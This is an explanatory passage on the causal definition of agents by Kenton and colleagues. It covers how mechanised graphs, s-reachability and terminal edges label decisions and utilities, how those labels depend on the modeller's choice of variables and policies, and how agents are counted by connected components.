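Assumption 2 also requires the agent to choose well in situations it never meets. In game theory, this requirement distinguishes a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which agents respond well in every part of the game that can be solved separately, from a Nash equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and may break things if it moves quickly. The second sees this and decides whether to patrol for breakages, which uses energy and may get in the first robot's way. After a quick move, the second robot gets 5 units of utility if it patrols and 4 if it doesn't. After a slow move, it gets 5 if it patrols and 6 if it doesn't.

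It is a Nash equilibrium for the first robot to move quickly and the second to patrol whatever happens, because the first would get 1 instead of 2 by slowing down. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because patrolling after a slow move is a mistake. But if the second robot learns from experience, it could easily settle on this policy, since it never sees a slow move and so the mistake never lowers its payoff. Learning may therefore not lead to a subgame perfect equilibrium unless the agents sometimes experiment.

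The difference affects which arrows the experimenter finds between mechanisms. In a situation $\mathrm{pa}$, an optimal agent picks the choice $d$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_u u \cdot \Pr(u \mid d, \mathrm{pa}),$$

where $u$ is the total of its utilities downstream of the decision. Another variable's mechanism matters to the agent's rule only if it can change these probabilities. Koller and Milch's criterion, the test with an imaginary extra parent, checks this on the graph alone. It is known as s-reachability. $V$ is s-reachable from $D$ if its extra parent $\hat V$ satisfies

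$$\hat V \not\perp U^D \mid D, \mathrm{Pa}^D,$$

where $U^D$ stands for the agent's utilities downstream of $D$, and $\not\perp$ means that information can still pass between the two sides. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the variable in the middle is known. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if that effect, or something further downstream, is known.

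In the job market example, the firm sees whether a worker went to university, which depends on both the worker's temperament and the worker's rule. Because the firm observes this common effect, knowing the rule helps it infer temperament, which determines its profit. The worker's rule is therefore s-reachable from the firm's decision. The worker already knows their own temperament, so the share of hard workers in the population doesn't affect their best choice, and there is no arrow from that share to the worker's rule.

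Hammond and colleagues show that if agents merely play best responses, a mechanism can also matter by changing how often the agent meets each situation. When no workers are lazy, a worker's rule can prescribe anything for lazy workers without loss. When some are lazy, that part of the rule has to be right, so the share of hard workers has an arrow into the worker's rule. This arrow is not terminal, because it disappears once the experimenter cuts temperament off from its effects, which include the worker's choice. The labels stay the same, but a mechanised graph reconstructed by s-reachability would lack the arrow.

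Some games have no subgame perfect equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues show that this can happen if even one agent has "insufficient recall", meaning that its decision rules depend on each other in a circle. The theorem doesn't apply to such games.

### Influence through one's own rule

Kenton and colleagues describe a two-agent game in which the procedure misses agent A. A's choice affects only B's utility. B's choice affects A's utility and must also affect B's own, because otherwise the procedure would miss B too. B does not see A's choice, so no path leads from A's choice to A's utility, which violates Assumption 1.

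For example, a restaurant decides how carefully to cook, and a diner decides whether to come before tasting anything. The diner's enjoyment depends on both choices. The restaurant earns the same from every visit however it cooks, and we assume that careful cooking costs it nothing extra. A policy of careful cooking attracts the diner, so the restaurant's policy affects its income, but only by changing the diner's policy.

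Leave-one-out discovery holds the diner's policy fixed while it tests the restaurant's. The quality of the food then has no effect on the restaurant's income, so every way of cooking is equally good for the restaurant and its policy does not respond to anything. The algorithm therefore labels the cooking and the restaurant's income as chance nodes, while it labels the visit as a decision and the diner's enjoyment as a utility.

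Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude agents that plan this way, since each agent takes the other agents' rules as given. Even if the restaurant did care about its reputation, the experiment would not show it, because it blocks the only way a reputation could benefit the restaurant. This is a serious gap, as many real agents choose their policies partly to influence other agents' policies. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do this and how to extend the algorithm to them.

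### Breaking ties

When the experimenter cuts a decision off from its effects, every choice becomes equally good. The second test for a terminal edge works only if the agent then stops responding. Assumption 3 guarantees this by excluding agents that choose between equally good options by habit or whim.

The mouse that repeats successful choices is such an agent. Suppose its first move is always to the right, and the experimenter stops its choice from affecting its position by using a floor that always carries it to the right. If the cheese is always there, the mouse succeeds every time and keeps choosing right. If the cheese is there in only 10% of trials, the mouse keeps switching and chooses right about half the time. Its rule therefore changes with how often the cheese is there, even though its choice has no effect. The algorithm removes the mark from the arrow, and the mouse's choice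 becomes a chance node.

This mouse meets all four of the weaker conditions that Kenton and colleagues give for finding a decision, so those conditions are not quite sufficient. They need at least some restriction on how agents behave when nothing is at stake.

A failure of Assumption 3 can also add a label. Suppose that when the chance of cheese is the same on both sides, the mouse prefers to end up on the right-hand square because it is warmer. It then responds to the ice even after the experimenter has cut the link between its position and the cheese, so the algorithm labels the position a utility. That label is arguably correct, because a tie-break that always favours the same outcome is hard to distinguish from a weak second goal.

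### Available interventions

Assumption 5 lets the experimenter do the copying and inverting that the proof uses, as well as the cuts. It also lets her find out what an agent can observe. If Mr Jones sees the rain but waters every day regardless, his behaviour doesn't reveal the information link. She can detect the link by making him follow a rule she chooses, such as watering only on dry days. Software can easily follow an imposed rule, but with people and most institutions, an experimenter can usually change things only within limits.

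Those limits can hide an agent. If the experimenter cannot change the ice or lower $q$ below 0.6, the mouse never switches, and the output is an ordinary causal graph.

Missing experiments can also produce a false label. Suppose an insurer recomputes its premiums every year from accident rates, using a formula that nobody revises, and the premiums influence how many policies it sells. The premium rule responds to the accident rate. To show that this response doesn't depend on the premium's effect on sales, the experimenter would have to make customers ignore the premium and check that the rule still responds. If she can't do that, she can't run the second test, so the algorithm never removes the mark and wrongly labels the premium a decision and accidents its utility.

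### Independent mechanisms

Much work in causal machine learning relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing how one variable depends on its causes does not change how any other variable depends on its own causes, and knowing one of these dependencies gives no information about the others. In the usual example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but air cools with height by the same physical law everywhere.

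Agents violate the principle because their decision rules depend on how the rest of the world works. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it fails for every agent's decision rule and for every mechanism relevant to such a rule. Methods based on the principle may therefore give wrong results on data about societies or data from AI systems that are still learning from rewards.

Assumption 4 keeps only a weak form of the principle. An ordinary variable's mechanism may respond to other mechanisms, but not through a terminal edge. If this fails, the algorithm labels a variable a decision when it isn't one. Finches' beaks may be an example. Over many generations, harder seeds favour thicker beaks, so the distribution of beaks responds to how survival depends on them. If beaks had no effect on survival, this response would stop. The edge therefore passes both tests, and the algorithm labels beak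 thickness a decision and survival its utility. People who think that nobody chose the beaks will call this a false positive. Their objection requires an idea of agency other than the test itself, because if the test defines agency, whatever passes is a decision. Assumption 4 is therefore a substantive claim only for people who have such an idea.

The recommender system rewarded for predicted clicks, by contrast, meets Assumption 4 but still misleads. Suppose the system can recommend a mild post or an extreme one, and the predicted chance of a click on the mild post is 50%. People whose opinions have not shifted click on extreme posts 30% of the time, but repeated exposure shifts opinions and raises this to 60%. A predictor trained on past users' clicks gives the extreme post 60%, so the system learns to recommend it. If opinions did not shift, the training data would give 30% and the system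 would recommend the mild post. Its policy therefore depends on how its posts change people.

Now suppose the engineers train the predictor only on people whom the system has never influenced. The predictor then gives the extreme post 0.3 in either case, and the system always recommends the mild one.

The procedure labels both systems correctly and identically. The recommendation is the decision, and predicted clicks are the utility. In the mechanised graph, however, the system trained on past users has an extra arrow from the mechanism of influenced opinions, $\tilde H_2$, to the mechanism of predicted clicks, $\tilde U$. Together with the terminal edge from $\tilde U$ to the decision rule $\tilde D$, this makes a path

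$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D,$$

which is the sign of goal-directed influence that the game graph cannot show. The safety verdict changes although no label does.

The conversion to a game graph and back loses this extra arrow. S-reachability adds arrows only into decision rules, so it cannot restore this one.

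## How the labels depend on the choice of variables and on what counts as a policy

The proof that the labels are correct assumes a list of variables already divided into ordinary variables and rules. In a real system, the modeller has to choose the variables and divide them. Two careful modellers may do this differently, so the same machine can pass the test for agency in one description and fail it in the other.

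### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Kenton and colleagues are confident that their method recognises people as agents, because people usually change what they do when told that their actions have different consequences. A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 °C, and someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. On a cold morning the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder, and the unit keeps running. The thermostat's rule has not responded to the change, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have made the switch close above 20 °C instead. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

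Both descriptions can use the same variables: the temperature reading, the position of the switch and the later temperature. They differ in what counts as changing the heater's mechanism. In one, the experimenter swaps the heater after the designers have finished, and in the other, before they start. Every mechanism needs a well-specified procedure for setting it, and in this example the labels depend on which procedure is chosen.

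The same holds for policies trained with reinforcement learning. Engineers usually freeze a policy after training, so it maps situations to actions in the same way whatever those actions lead to. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the learned policy. They consider this an insight as well as an inconvenience, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

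One online critic objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical object, and a thermostat plus its designers is not one in any ordinary sense. Another, more practical difficulty is that an engineer who deploys a frozen policy deploys only part of the system that passed the test. If somebody reversed the controls, the training process would adapt, but the deployed policy would keep steering the wrong way. The label is therefore evidence of what the training selected for, but a poor guide to how the policy will react to changes after deployment.

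### Three policies with fixed weights

A second critique tests the division on three policies whose weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, no longer change.

The first policy was learned in a three-square world where the cheese was always on the left, and it always goes left. Like the clockwork toy, it does not change direction when the cheese is moved, so the critic agrees that it is not an agent.

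The second policy had the same training, but it observes the squares and has learned to move towards the cheese. When the cheese moves to the right, the policy does too, so the critic thinks it is right to call it an agent. The procedure does not label it an agent. Let $C$ be the side where the cheese is, so that the policy's rule is $D = C$. Moving the cheese changes $C$ and therefore $D$, but not the rule, so there is no arrow into the mechanism $\tilde D$. Even for a mouse that adapts perfectly, there would be no arrow from the cheese's distribution to its rule once it can see the cheese, just as Mr Jones's rule does not respond to the rainfall if he looks outside first.

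A better experiment changes what the moves do. On the original ice, a policy that heads for the cheese gets it 75% of the time. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25% of the time, heading away from the cheese gets it 75% of the time. An adaptive mouse would learn to head away, while the frozen policy would continue to head for the cheese.

A modeller might try to get the critic's answer by leaving $C$ out of the graph. The mechanism of $D$ is then just the frequency of moves to the right, which does change with the cheese's distribution, so an arrow appears. However, the arrow fails the second condition for a terminal edge. On a floor that always carries the mouse to the right, the policy would still head for whichever side the cheese was on, although its choice no longer had any effect. (Leaving out $C$ also gives the choice and the outcome a hidden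 common cause, which the definition of a causal game excludes.)

The third policy is a language model with fixed weights that acts in an open-world simulation. When somebody lowers the strength of gravity, the model observes the change, reasons about it in its context (the text it has received and produced so far), and then moves differently. To the critic this is clearly an agent. Whether it is one under the causal definition depends on what the modeller calls the policy. The function from the whole context to the next action stays fixed, like the rule of always going left, but the model's way of moving, given what it has read so far, has changed because its actions now have different effects.

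| System | What the modeller calls the policy | Change tested | Does the policy respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | The frozen rule | Cheese moves to the right | No |
| Always goes left | Whatever rule training produces | Cheese moves to the right before training | Yes |
| Heads for the cheese it sees | The frozen rule $D = C$ | Ice reverses most moves | No |
| Heads for the cheese it sees | The frequency of moves to the right | Cheese moves | Yes, even if moves have no effect |
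| Language model | The function from whole context to action | Gravity falls | No |
| Language model | The way of moving at a given point in the context | Gravity falls | Yes |

The critic's third case is a thought experiment. MacDermott and colleagues think language models adapt partly by learning from others, since people can teach them some things in the prompt, but they report no experiment. Responding to the prompt is also not enough to establish agency, as the cheese-seeing policy shows.

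A text version of the mouse's game could test for the rest. The model would get a prompt with a record of fifty earlier trials and choose the next move. The experimenter would first compare the model's choices when the records come from the original ice and when they come from ice that reverses most moves. If the choices differed, she would then use records from a floor where the choice doesn't affect which way the mouse goes, and vary only where the cheese usually was. A model that uses the record to get the cheese would have no reason to change its move. A model that has only learned to write "right" after many mentions of cheese on the right would still change its move and fail the test.

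### Where one round ends and the next begins

Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the 2021 work on agent incentives, raised the general problem in a comment on the online summary by Kenton and colleagues. He thought the definition worked well once the variables were divided into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but saw no way to obtain that division for a physical system. It would require knowing what counts as a policy, and which of the policy's causes count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. They can only be representations, because an action cannot physically influence the policy that produces it. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen and, if so, how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle must be. He doubted that such questions have objectively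 right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to do it.

The commenter who had questioned the direction of the arrows similarly argued that the formalism gives no rule for telling object-level variables from mechanism variables, so the object-level variables are whichever ones the modeller puts in the object-level graph. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier diagram for drawing a decision rule as an ordinary node. Yet their own graph of the recommender system has an ordinary node for the system's model of the user's original opinions, and the commenter regarded that model as a mechanism.

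Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed with Carey that the formalism relies on a division of the variables. But he thought the paper should have drawn more attention to its bandit example, in which the division follows naturally from the object-level variables of a repeated game.

Suppose a bandit program plays two rounds with arms $a$ and $b$, which pay a reward with probabilities $\theta_a = 0.8$ and $\theta_b = 0.3$. It picks its first arm at random. In the second round it picks the same arm again if that arm paid, and the other arm if it didn't. The probability that it picks $a$ in the second round is

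$$\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta_b) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75.$$

If the two arms swap their payoffs, this probability falls to $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$. A modeller can describe the program in at least three ways:

1. The first arm and its reward are information that the program has when it picks the second arm. Its rule is then "repeat after a reward, otherwise switch", whatever the arms pay. The rule never changes, so there is no agent.
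2. The second-round policy is either "pick $a$" or "pick $b$", and the first round determines which. An ordinary variable (the first reward) now influences a mechanism, so the procedure stops with an error.
3. The modeller removes the first arm and reward from the graph but keeps their effects, and then merges the mechanisms of the two rounds. The policy is now "pick $a$" in 75% of runs under the original payoffs and in 25% under the swapped ones, so an arrow runs from the reward's mechanism to the policy.

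The third description also satisfies the second condition for a terminal edge. If both arms give a reward with the same probability $\theta$, the choice of arm makes no difference to the reward. The program then picks $a$ with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for every $\theta$, so its policy does not respond to the reward probability. Under this description, the program therefore counts as an agent, with the arm as its decision and the reward as its utility.

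The third description is the natural one if the game repeats and the player learns only between rounds, as Kenton and colleagues assume for the mouse. Quantities that vary from one round to the next are then ordinary variables, and whatever governs their variation is a mechanism. This answers Carey for laboratory mice and bandit programs, but for systems without obvious rounds the problem remains in another form.

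Whether the language model in the simulation passes the test depends on what counts as a round. If a round is a whole session, the model's adaptation to weaker gravity happens within a round, as part of a fixed function, and the model fails. If a round is a single jump, the record of earlier jumps works like the bandit program's memory, and the model can pass. The disagreement about the recommender system also comes from how rounds are defined. If each round brings a new user, the system's model of the user's opinions is an ordinary variable that differs from round to round. If each round is another post for the same user, that model builds up over many rounds and is more like a mechanism.

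MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add mechanism nodes for the mechanism nodes to represent preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to preserve one's agency. This might also let one graph contain the model's jumps, its current way of jumping and the training that produced it. The existing algorithms handle only one layer of mechanisms.

A theorem shows how much freedom there is in deciding what counts as a policy. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as a function $\lambda$ from histories of actions and observations to probabilities over the next action. This makes an agent the same thing as a policy that takes the whole history into account. They then consider a set of other policies, called a basis, and a learning rule $\sigma$ that selects one of them after each history. The basis and the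 rule together reproduce the agent if

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

for every history $h$ that can occur. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment there are infinitely many bases that do this without containing the agent itself. Even the policy that always goes left can be described as a search among policies. Take one policy that goes left on odd rounds and right on even rounds, and another that does the reverse. A rule that switches between them every round always goes left.

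The causal test still constrains the modeller despite this freedom. Consider a basis of two policies, one that heads for the side where the cheese last was and one that heads for the opposite side. For the mouse to go left every time, its learning rule must select the first policy after the cheese was on the left and the second after it was on the right. If the modeller treats the selected policy as the mechanism, the mechanism responds to the cheese's distribution even though the mouse's behaviour never changes. But it would respond in the same way on a floor where the mouse's choice had no effect, so the arrow is not terminal and the procedure still finds no agent. Hiding an agent by redescription is much easier, because a modeller can turn any learner into a fixed rule by treating everything the system has ever observed as information available at the decision.

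### Inherited and proper agency

Everitt replied that the spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. It therefore reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant.

On this view, the earlier example of the finches' beaks is not a false positive, because the beaks inherit agency from natural selection. The view is consistent, but it makes the label very broad, since almost anything that selection or design has shaped for a purpose would receive it if the experimenter could make her changes early enough and wait long enough. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over evolutionary time. Both respond to the cold, and we cannot tell from a decision label alone whether the response takes a minute or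 a hundred thousand years.

Everitt was also interested in a narrower class he called "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not merely inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. He thought a human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not quite. He described these ideas as half-developed and gave no formal definition.

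One could test for proper agency by waiting until the system exists, then changing the mechanisms around it and giving it time to learn, without letting anyone redesign or retrain it. The thermostat, the policy that always goes left and the policy that heads for the cheese would fail. A person and the bandit program would pass. A language model would pass to the extent that it adapts in context for the sake of some outcome. The result is close to what an engineer needs to know before deploying a system whose weights will stay fixed.

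Even so, proper agency depends on what the modeller calls the policy. One could describe a newborn child as a function from every possible life history to actions. Evolution shaped this function and nothing that happens later changes it, so on this description people are not proper agents either. Requiring every mechanism to be measurable gives a good reason to reject this description, since measuring the function would mean running the same child through many different lives. That reason is much weaker for a language model. Engineers can copy the model, give it any context and sample its next action repeatedly, so they can measure the mechanisms in both competing descriptions.

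### A thermometer in three graphs

The labels also depend on which ordinary variables the modeller includes, even when everyone agrees on which variables are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint $B$, which influences the thermometer $T$ that a workshop builds. The thermometer influences whether the reading is correct, $C$.

The first modeller includes all three variables. The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature in, say, Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or if the workshop interpreted blueprints by a different convention. The edge from the mechanism of correctness is terminal, unlike the edge from the workshop's convention. The blueprint is therefore a decision, and the correct reading is its utility.

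The second modeller leaves out the blueprint. Changing the temperature scale now changes the thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision, and correctness is still the utility. The two graphs are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism, $\tilde T$, means something different in each. In the first graph, it is the workshop's way of turning a blueprint into a thermometer, which does not depend on the scale. In the second, it is the overall distribution of thermometers, which includes whatever the designer would have done.

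The third modeller leaves out the correctness variable. The designer adapts the blueprint to the workshop's convention to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the utility node.

In general, if the modeller leaves out a utility but includes its parents, the procedure labels the parents as utilities. If she leaves out a decision but includes its children, it labels the children as decisions. The mouse shows what each omission does to predictions:

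- Without the cheese, the graph is just $D \to X$. The mouse adapts to the ice and its position has no children, so the position becomes the utility. The mouse seems to want the right-hand square for itself.
- Without the choice, the graph is $X \to U$. When the chance that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse's frequency of ending up on the right drops from 75% to 25%, so its position becomes the decision.

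A modeller who leaves the cheese's position out of the graph may conclude that the mouse wants the right-hand square. She will correctly predict its response to every change in the ice, but she will be wrong once someone moves the cheese. The labels are reliable for interventions that the graph can represent, and they may fail for others. The cheese may also stop being a utility in a larger graph. If the mouse would lose interest in cheese that no longer fed it, then adding a variable for nourishment would make the cheese a means. Valuing something "for its own sake" therefore means only that no variable further downstream in the graph explains the response.

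Kenton and colleagues offer some rules for choosing variables. There should be a clear way to measure and set each variable, and each should represent something the modeller cares about. The values of each variable should cover all the possibilities without overlapping. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one excludes a value of another. These rules eliminate some bad choices, but all three thermometer graphs satisfy them.

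### An animal that moves across a grid

In the thermometer example, the variables already fit the agent well. The critic who proposed the three policies also considered a simulated world, like Minecraft's, in which each node stands for a place and its value is a property of that place, such as its colour. Agents move through such a world, so no single node is an agent. The critic's naive guess was that the procedure would label everything an agent.

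A small case suggests that the procedure could just as easily find no decision. Suppose the mouse has to move from the middle square to one side, and there is no ice. The only variables are whether the left square is occupied, whether the right square is occupied, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, so none represents the mouse's choice. When the cheese moves from right to left, the mouse goes left, and the rules for both squares seem to respond. But leave-one-out discovery holds one square fixed while it tests the other. If the experimenter forces the right square to be occupied, the left square stays empty wherever the cheese is, and if she forces the right square to be empty, the left square is always occupied. Neither square's rule responds directly to the cheese, so the procedure finds no decision.

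This graph breaks the rule about logical independence, because a mouse in the left square cannot also be in the right one. Replacing the two occupancy variables with a single variable for the mouse's position fixes this, and the procedure then finds an agent again, as it did in the graph $X \to U$. To define that variable, however, the modeller must already have picked out the mouse as one thing that persists as it moves between squares. The procedure therefore shows only that the mouse's movements serve a goal.

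Researchers in causal representation learning try to learn suitable variables from raw data such as images. For a grid, such a method would have to combine the properties of many places into a few broader variables, and an intervention on a broad variable would have to correspond to something people can do to the places. "Put the mouse in the right-hand square" meets this requirement well. "Make the mouse choose right" is less clear, because there are many ways to do it and their side effects may differ.

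Another obstacle is that this research mostly relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which agents violate. A method that favours variables with independent mechanisms might therefore favour descriptions without agents. In the first of the bandit program's three descriptions, for example, the rule "repeat after a reward, otherwise switch" stays the same whatever the arms pay, so the mechanisms are independent. In the third, the policy depends on the payoffs, so a search guided by independence would favour the first, which has no agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that their algorithm can identify where the principle fails, so that other methods can apply the principle only where it holds, but the algorithm can be run only after the variables have been chosen.

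### Whether frame-dependence is a defect

Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the choice of variables, which they call a frame. MacDermott and colleagues add that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a graph of his sprinkler and lawn, although he could still walk around his garden. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and argue that any measurement of agency must depend on a frame.

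They start from an account of agency with four conditions, which they take largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each condition requires a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. For a program that processes its observations with a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can depend on this choice.
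- It is the source of its own actions. Here Abel and colleagues rely on the causal definition of agents and its dependence on the choice of variables.
- It has a goal. One could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° as having the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- It adapts. A policy that maps inputs to actions changes its output when the input changes, but it always gives the same output for the same input. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes of behaviour count.

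The last point generalizes the problem of the cheese-seeing policy and the language model. The argument about goals is weaker against a test based on experiments. Observed behaviour alone is compatible with many goals, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good. But a system with that goal would have no reason to adapt, so seeing a system adapt to an intervention can be evidence against that goal. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that interventions can help to determine a system's rewards.

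They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that observers have several plausible frames to choose from, but they are less convincing when they call the choice arbitrary, since some frames are plainly worse than others for a given purpose. For example, a graph without the cheese is a bad frame for someone who plans to move it.

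Agency labels depend on modelling choices, much as velocity depends on a frame of reference. This causes no trouble in physics because exact rules convert a velocity from one frame to another, but there are only partial rules for converting agency labels. If a modeller removes the blueprint from the thermometer graph, she can predict from the rule about missing decisions that the decision label will move to the thermometer. The two graphs then describe the same situation at different levels of detail, so the difference in labels is harmless. No comparable rule covers a change in what counts as a round or a policy, although such a change can make an agent appear or disappear.

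In the discussion below the online summary, Zachary Kenton said he expected that merging variables into broader ones could change the number of agents and which variables are decisions and utilities, but not whether there is any agency at all. He said he had no results on this. But the paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure discovers agents. The examples in this section support that warning, since the bandit program becomes an agent only after the modeller removes the first round from the graph, and the mouse on the grid becomes one only after the modeller merges the squares.

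This dependence is useful to a researcher with a definite question, because she has to specify what she may change, when she may change it and how long the system has to respond. It becomes a problem when someone reports only that a system is or is not an agent, and others take the label as a property of the system itself. For example, "not an agent" could be a correct label for a language model's frozen weights, but a reader could wrongly infer from it that the model will not adjust its behaviour when its surroundings change.

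Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention the option, following Dennett, of preferring the one with the most predictive or explanatory power. That would favour including the cheese in the mouse's graph. This criterion is less decisive for the language model, because someone who completely knew the function from whole contexts to actions could predict every move that the description in terms of changing policies predicts. However, a person can learn the description in terms of changing policies from a manageable number of trials, so the choice between the two depends partly on how much data the observer can collect.

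## Counting agents by connected components

Once the decisions and utilities are labelled, Kenton and colleagues use only the terminal edges to determine how many agents there are and which nodes belong to each. If a terminal edge joins the mechanisms of a decision and a utility, the two belong to the same agent. So do any two nodes whose mechanisms are connected by a chain of terminal edges, whichever way the edges point. A node and all the nodes connected to it in this way form a connected component, and each component is one agent. The mouse's graph has a single terminal edge, so it contains one agent, made up of the mouse's choice and whether it gets the cheese.

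Nothing else in the graph affects the count. Two decisions belong to different agents unless terminal edges connect them, even if one decision influences the other or is visible to whoever makes the other.

### The assumption behind the count

The proof that the procedure is correct starts from a game whose agents are already known. For each agent, Kenton and colleagues define an agent subgraph. Its nodes are the agent's decisions and utilities, and it has an edge from a decision $D$ to a utility $U$ if some directed path leads from $D$ to $U$ without passing through another of the agent's utilities. The decision-utility subgraph combines all the agents' subgraphs. Assumption 1 is that every connected component of the decision-utility subgraph is the subgraph of a single agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.

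Given the other assumptions, the terminal edges are these same edges reversed, so the two graphs have the same components and the count is correct. The theorem therefore gives the counting rule no independent support, because it shows only that the rule finds the true agents whenever the true agents are connected components.

Kenton and colleagues make this assumption because an agent whose subgraph had two separate parts could reason about the decisions in one part without considering the other. No experiment could then show whether one agent or two made the decisions. They call the assumption a simplifying one, less benign than their others, and admit that it excludes cases a modeller might want to include.

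The assumption is stricter than the procedure needs in one respect. Suppose a worker values a bonus at 1 for its own sake, and also values a trip that only the bonus can pay for. Every path from her effort to the trip goes through the bonus, so the trip is isolated in her subgraph and the assumption fails. The procedure still groups all three nodes together. If the trip is worth 2, she works for the bonus. If a change of plan makes the trip worth −2, getting the bonus would leave her worse off, so she stops. Her decision rule therefore responds to the trip's mechanism, and it would stop responding if her effort had no effect on the bonus.

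### The actor and the critic

Counting by connected components works well for the actor-critic system. One terminal edge joins the actor's choice to the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the other joins the critic's estimates to the score for their accuracy. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so there are two agents, even though the critic's rule influences the actor's rule and the actor's choice influences the reward used to measure the critic's accuracy.

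Now suppose a modeller keeps only the action, the state and the reward. If someone swaps the rewards of the two actions and retrains the system, the actor still switches actions. In this smaller graph, the critic is part of the process that produces the action, so the experimenter no longer holds the critic's rule fixed. The actor's response therefore appears as a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the actor's rule. The graph now has one agent, with the action as its decision and the reward as its utility. The path from the decision to the utility includes both the state and the reward, so the usual criteria imply that the system has an incentive to influence them, as most engineers would expect.

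Kenton and colleagues consider a coarse single-agent graph of this kind an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. The graph in Christiano's puzzle also has one agent, but it is wrong because it includes both the critic's estimates and the action but treats the action as a chance node. A modeller may merge the actor into a larger agent by leaving out the variables that separate them, but a graph that keeps those variables must show that the actor responds to them.

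Roman Leventov, the commenter who had questioned the direction of the arrows in Kenton and colleagues' online summary, preferred a single agent here too. He modelled a standard actor-critic algorithm from Sutton and Barto's textbook and concluded that the action was still a decision, but that the critic's estimates were best seen as part of the mechanism behind it. His graph resembles the coarse one. Both sides would expect the same results from the same experiments, but they disagree about how much detail to include. An engineer who can retrain the critic separately has a reason to keep it in the graph.

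### Several decisions with one score

The second case the procedure handles correctly is Langlois and Everitt's agent whose actions a human may overrule. In the version Kenton and colleagues analyse, the agent makes two successive decisions, and a single utility depends on the outcome. Terminal edges run from the utility's mechanism to both decision rules, so both decisions are in the same component and the procedure finds one agent.

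The human is not counted as an agent because the graph represents her overruling as chance, like the ice in the mouse example. If she overruled the agent to achieve an outcome of her own, her decision rule would respond to that outcome's mechanism and she would be a second agent. If the outcome were instead the agent's utility node, the procedure would put her decisions in the same component as the agent's.

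The count also depends on how the modeller records the score. Suppose there is one reward after each decision instead of a single total. The first decision influences the state in which the second one starts, so both decisions affect the second reward. That reward connects them, and there is still one agent. But if the environment resets after the first reward, the first decision no longer affects the second reward, and the same program counts as two agents, one for each round. Adding the two rewards into a single node would make it one agent again.

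### One person with two pursuits

The procedure can divide a person in the same way. Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn in the morning and plays chess in the evening. He wants green grass and he wants to win at chess, and neither activity affects the outcome of the other. If someone changes how grass responds to water, he changes only how he waters, and if the chess club changes its scoring, he changes only how he plays. The terminal edges form two separate pairs, so the procedure identifies two agents, and its output doesn't show that both are Mr Jones.

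Kenton and colleagues' reason for the assumption is sound for experiments on these variables, because a gardener and a chess player who had never met would produce exactly the same results as Mr Jones. A wider graph might make the two situations distinguishable. If watering tires Mr Jones and makes him lose more games, it affects both of his utilities, and he has to weigh one against the other. The mechanism of the chess result then has a terminal edge to his rule for watering, and the two pursuits count as one agent. If the gardener and the chess player were strangers, the gardener's tiredness would not affect the chess player's games.

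A modeller could also add a node for Mr Jones's overall happiness, to which both pursuits contribute. This would give the right count, but she would already need to know that both pursuits belong to the same man.

### Two parties with one goal

The opposite mistake occurs when separate agents share a utility. Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with an assistance game, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human who knows her own preferences makes two decisions. A robot that doesn't know them also makes two decisions, after watching what she does. All four decisions affect one shared utility. The utility's mechanism has a terminal edge to each of the four rules, so the procedure puts all four decisions in one component and counts a single agent. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanised graph is correct in this case and the grouping is wrong.

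A simpler version shows why the error matters. A woman wants tea or coffee with equal probability, and raises her left or right hand. A robot sees the hand and brings one of the drinks. The utility is 1 if it brings the drink she wanted and 0 otherwise. A single agent choosing one policy for both of them would assign a hand to each drink and get a utility of 1 every time. But two separate agents could get stuck with a policy where she always raises her left hand and the robot always brings tea, which gets 0.5 on average. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the robot ignores her hand and she raises the same hand whichever drink she wants. A modeller who accepts the merged graph would miss this possibility.

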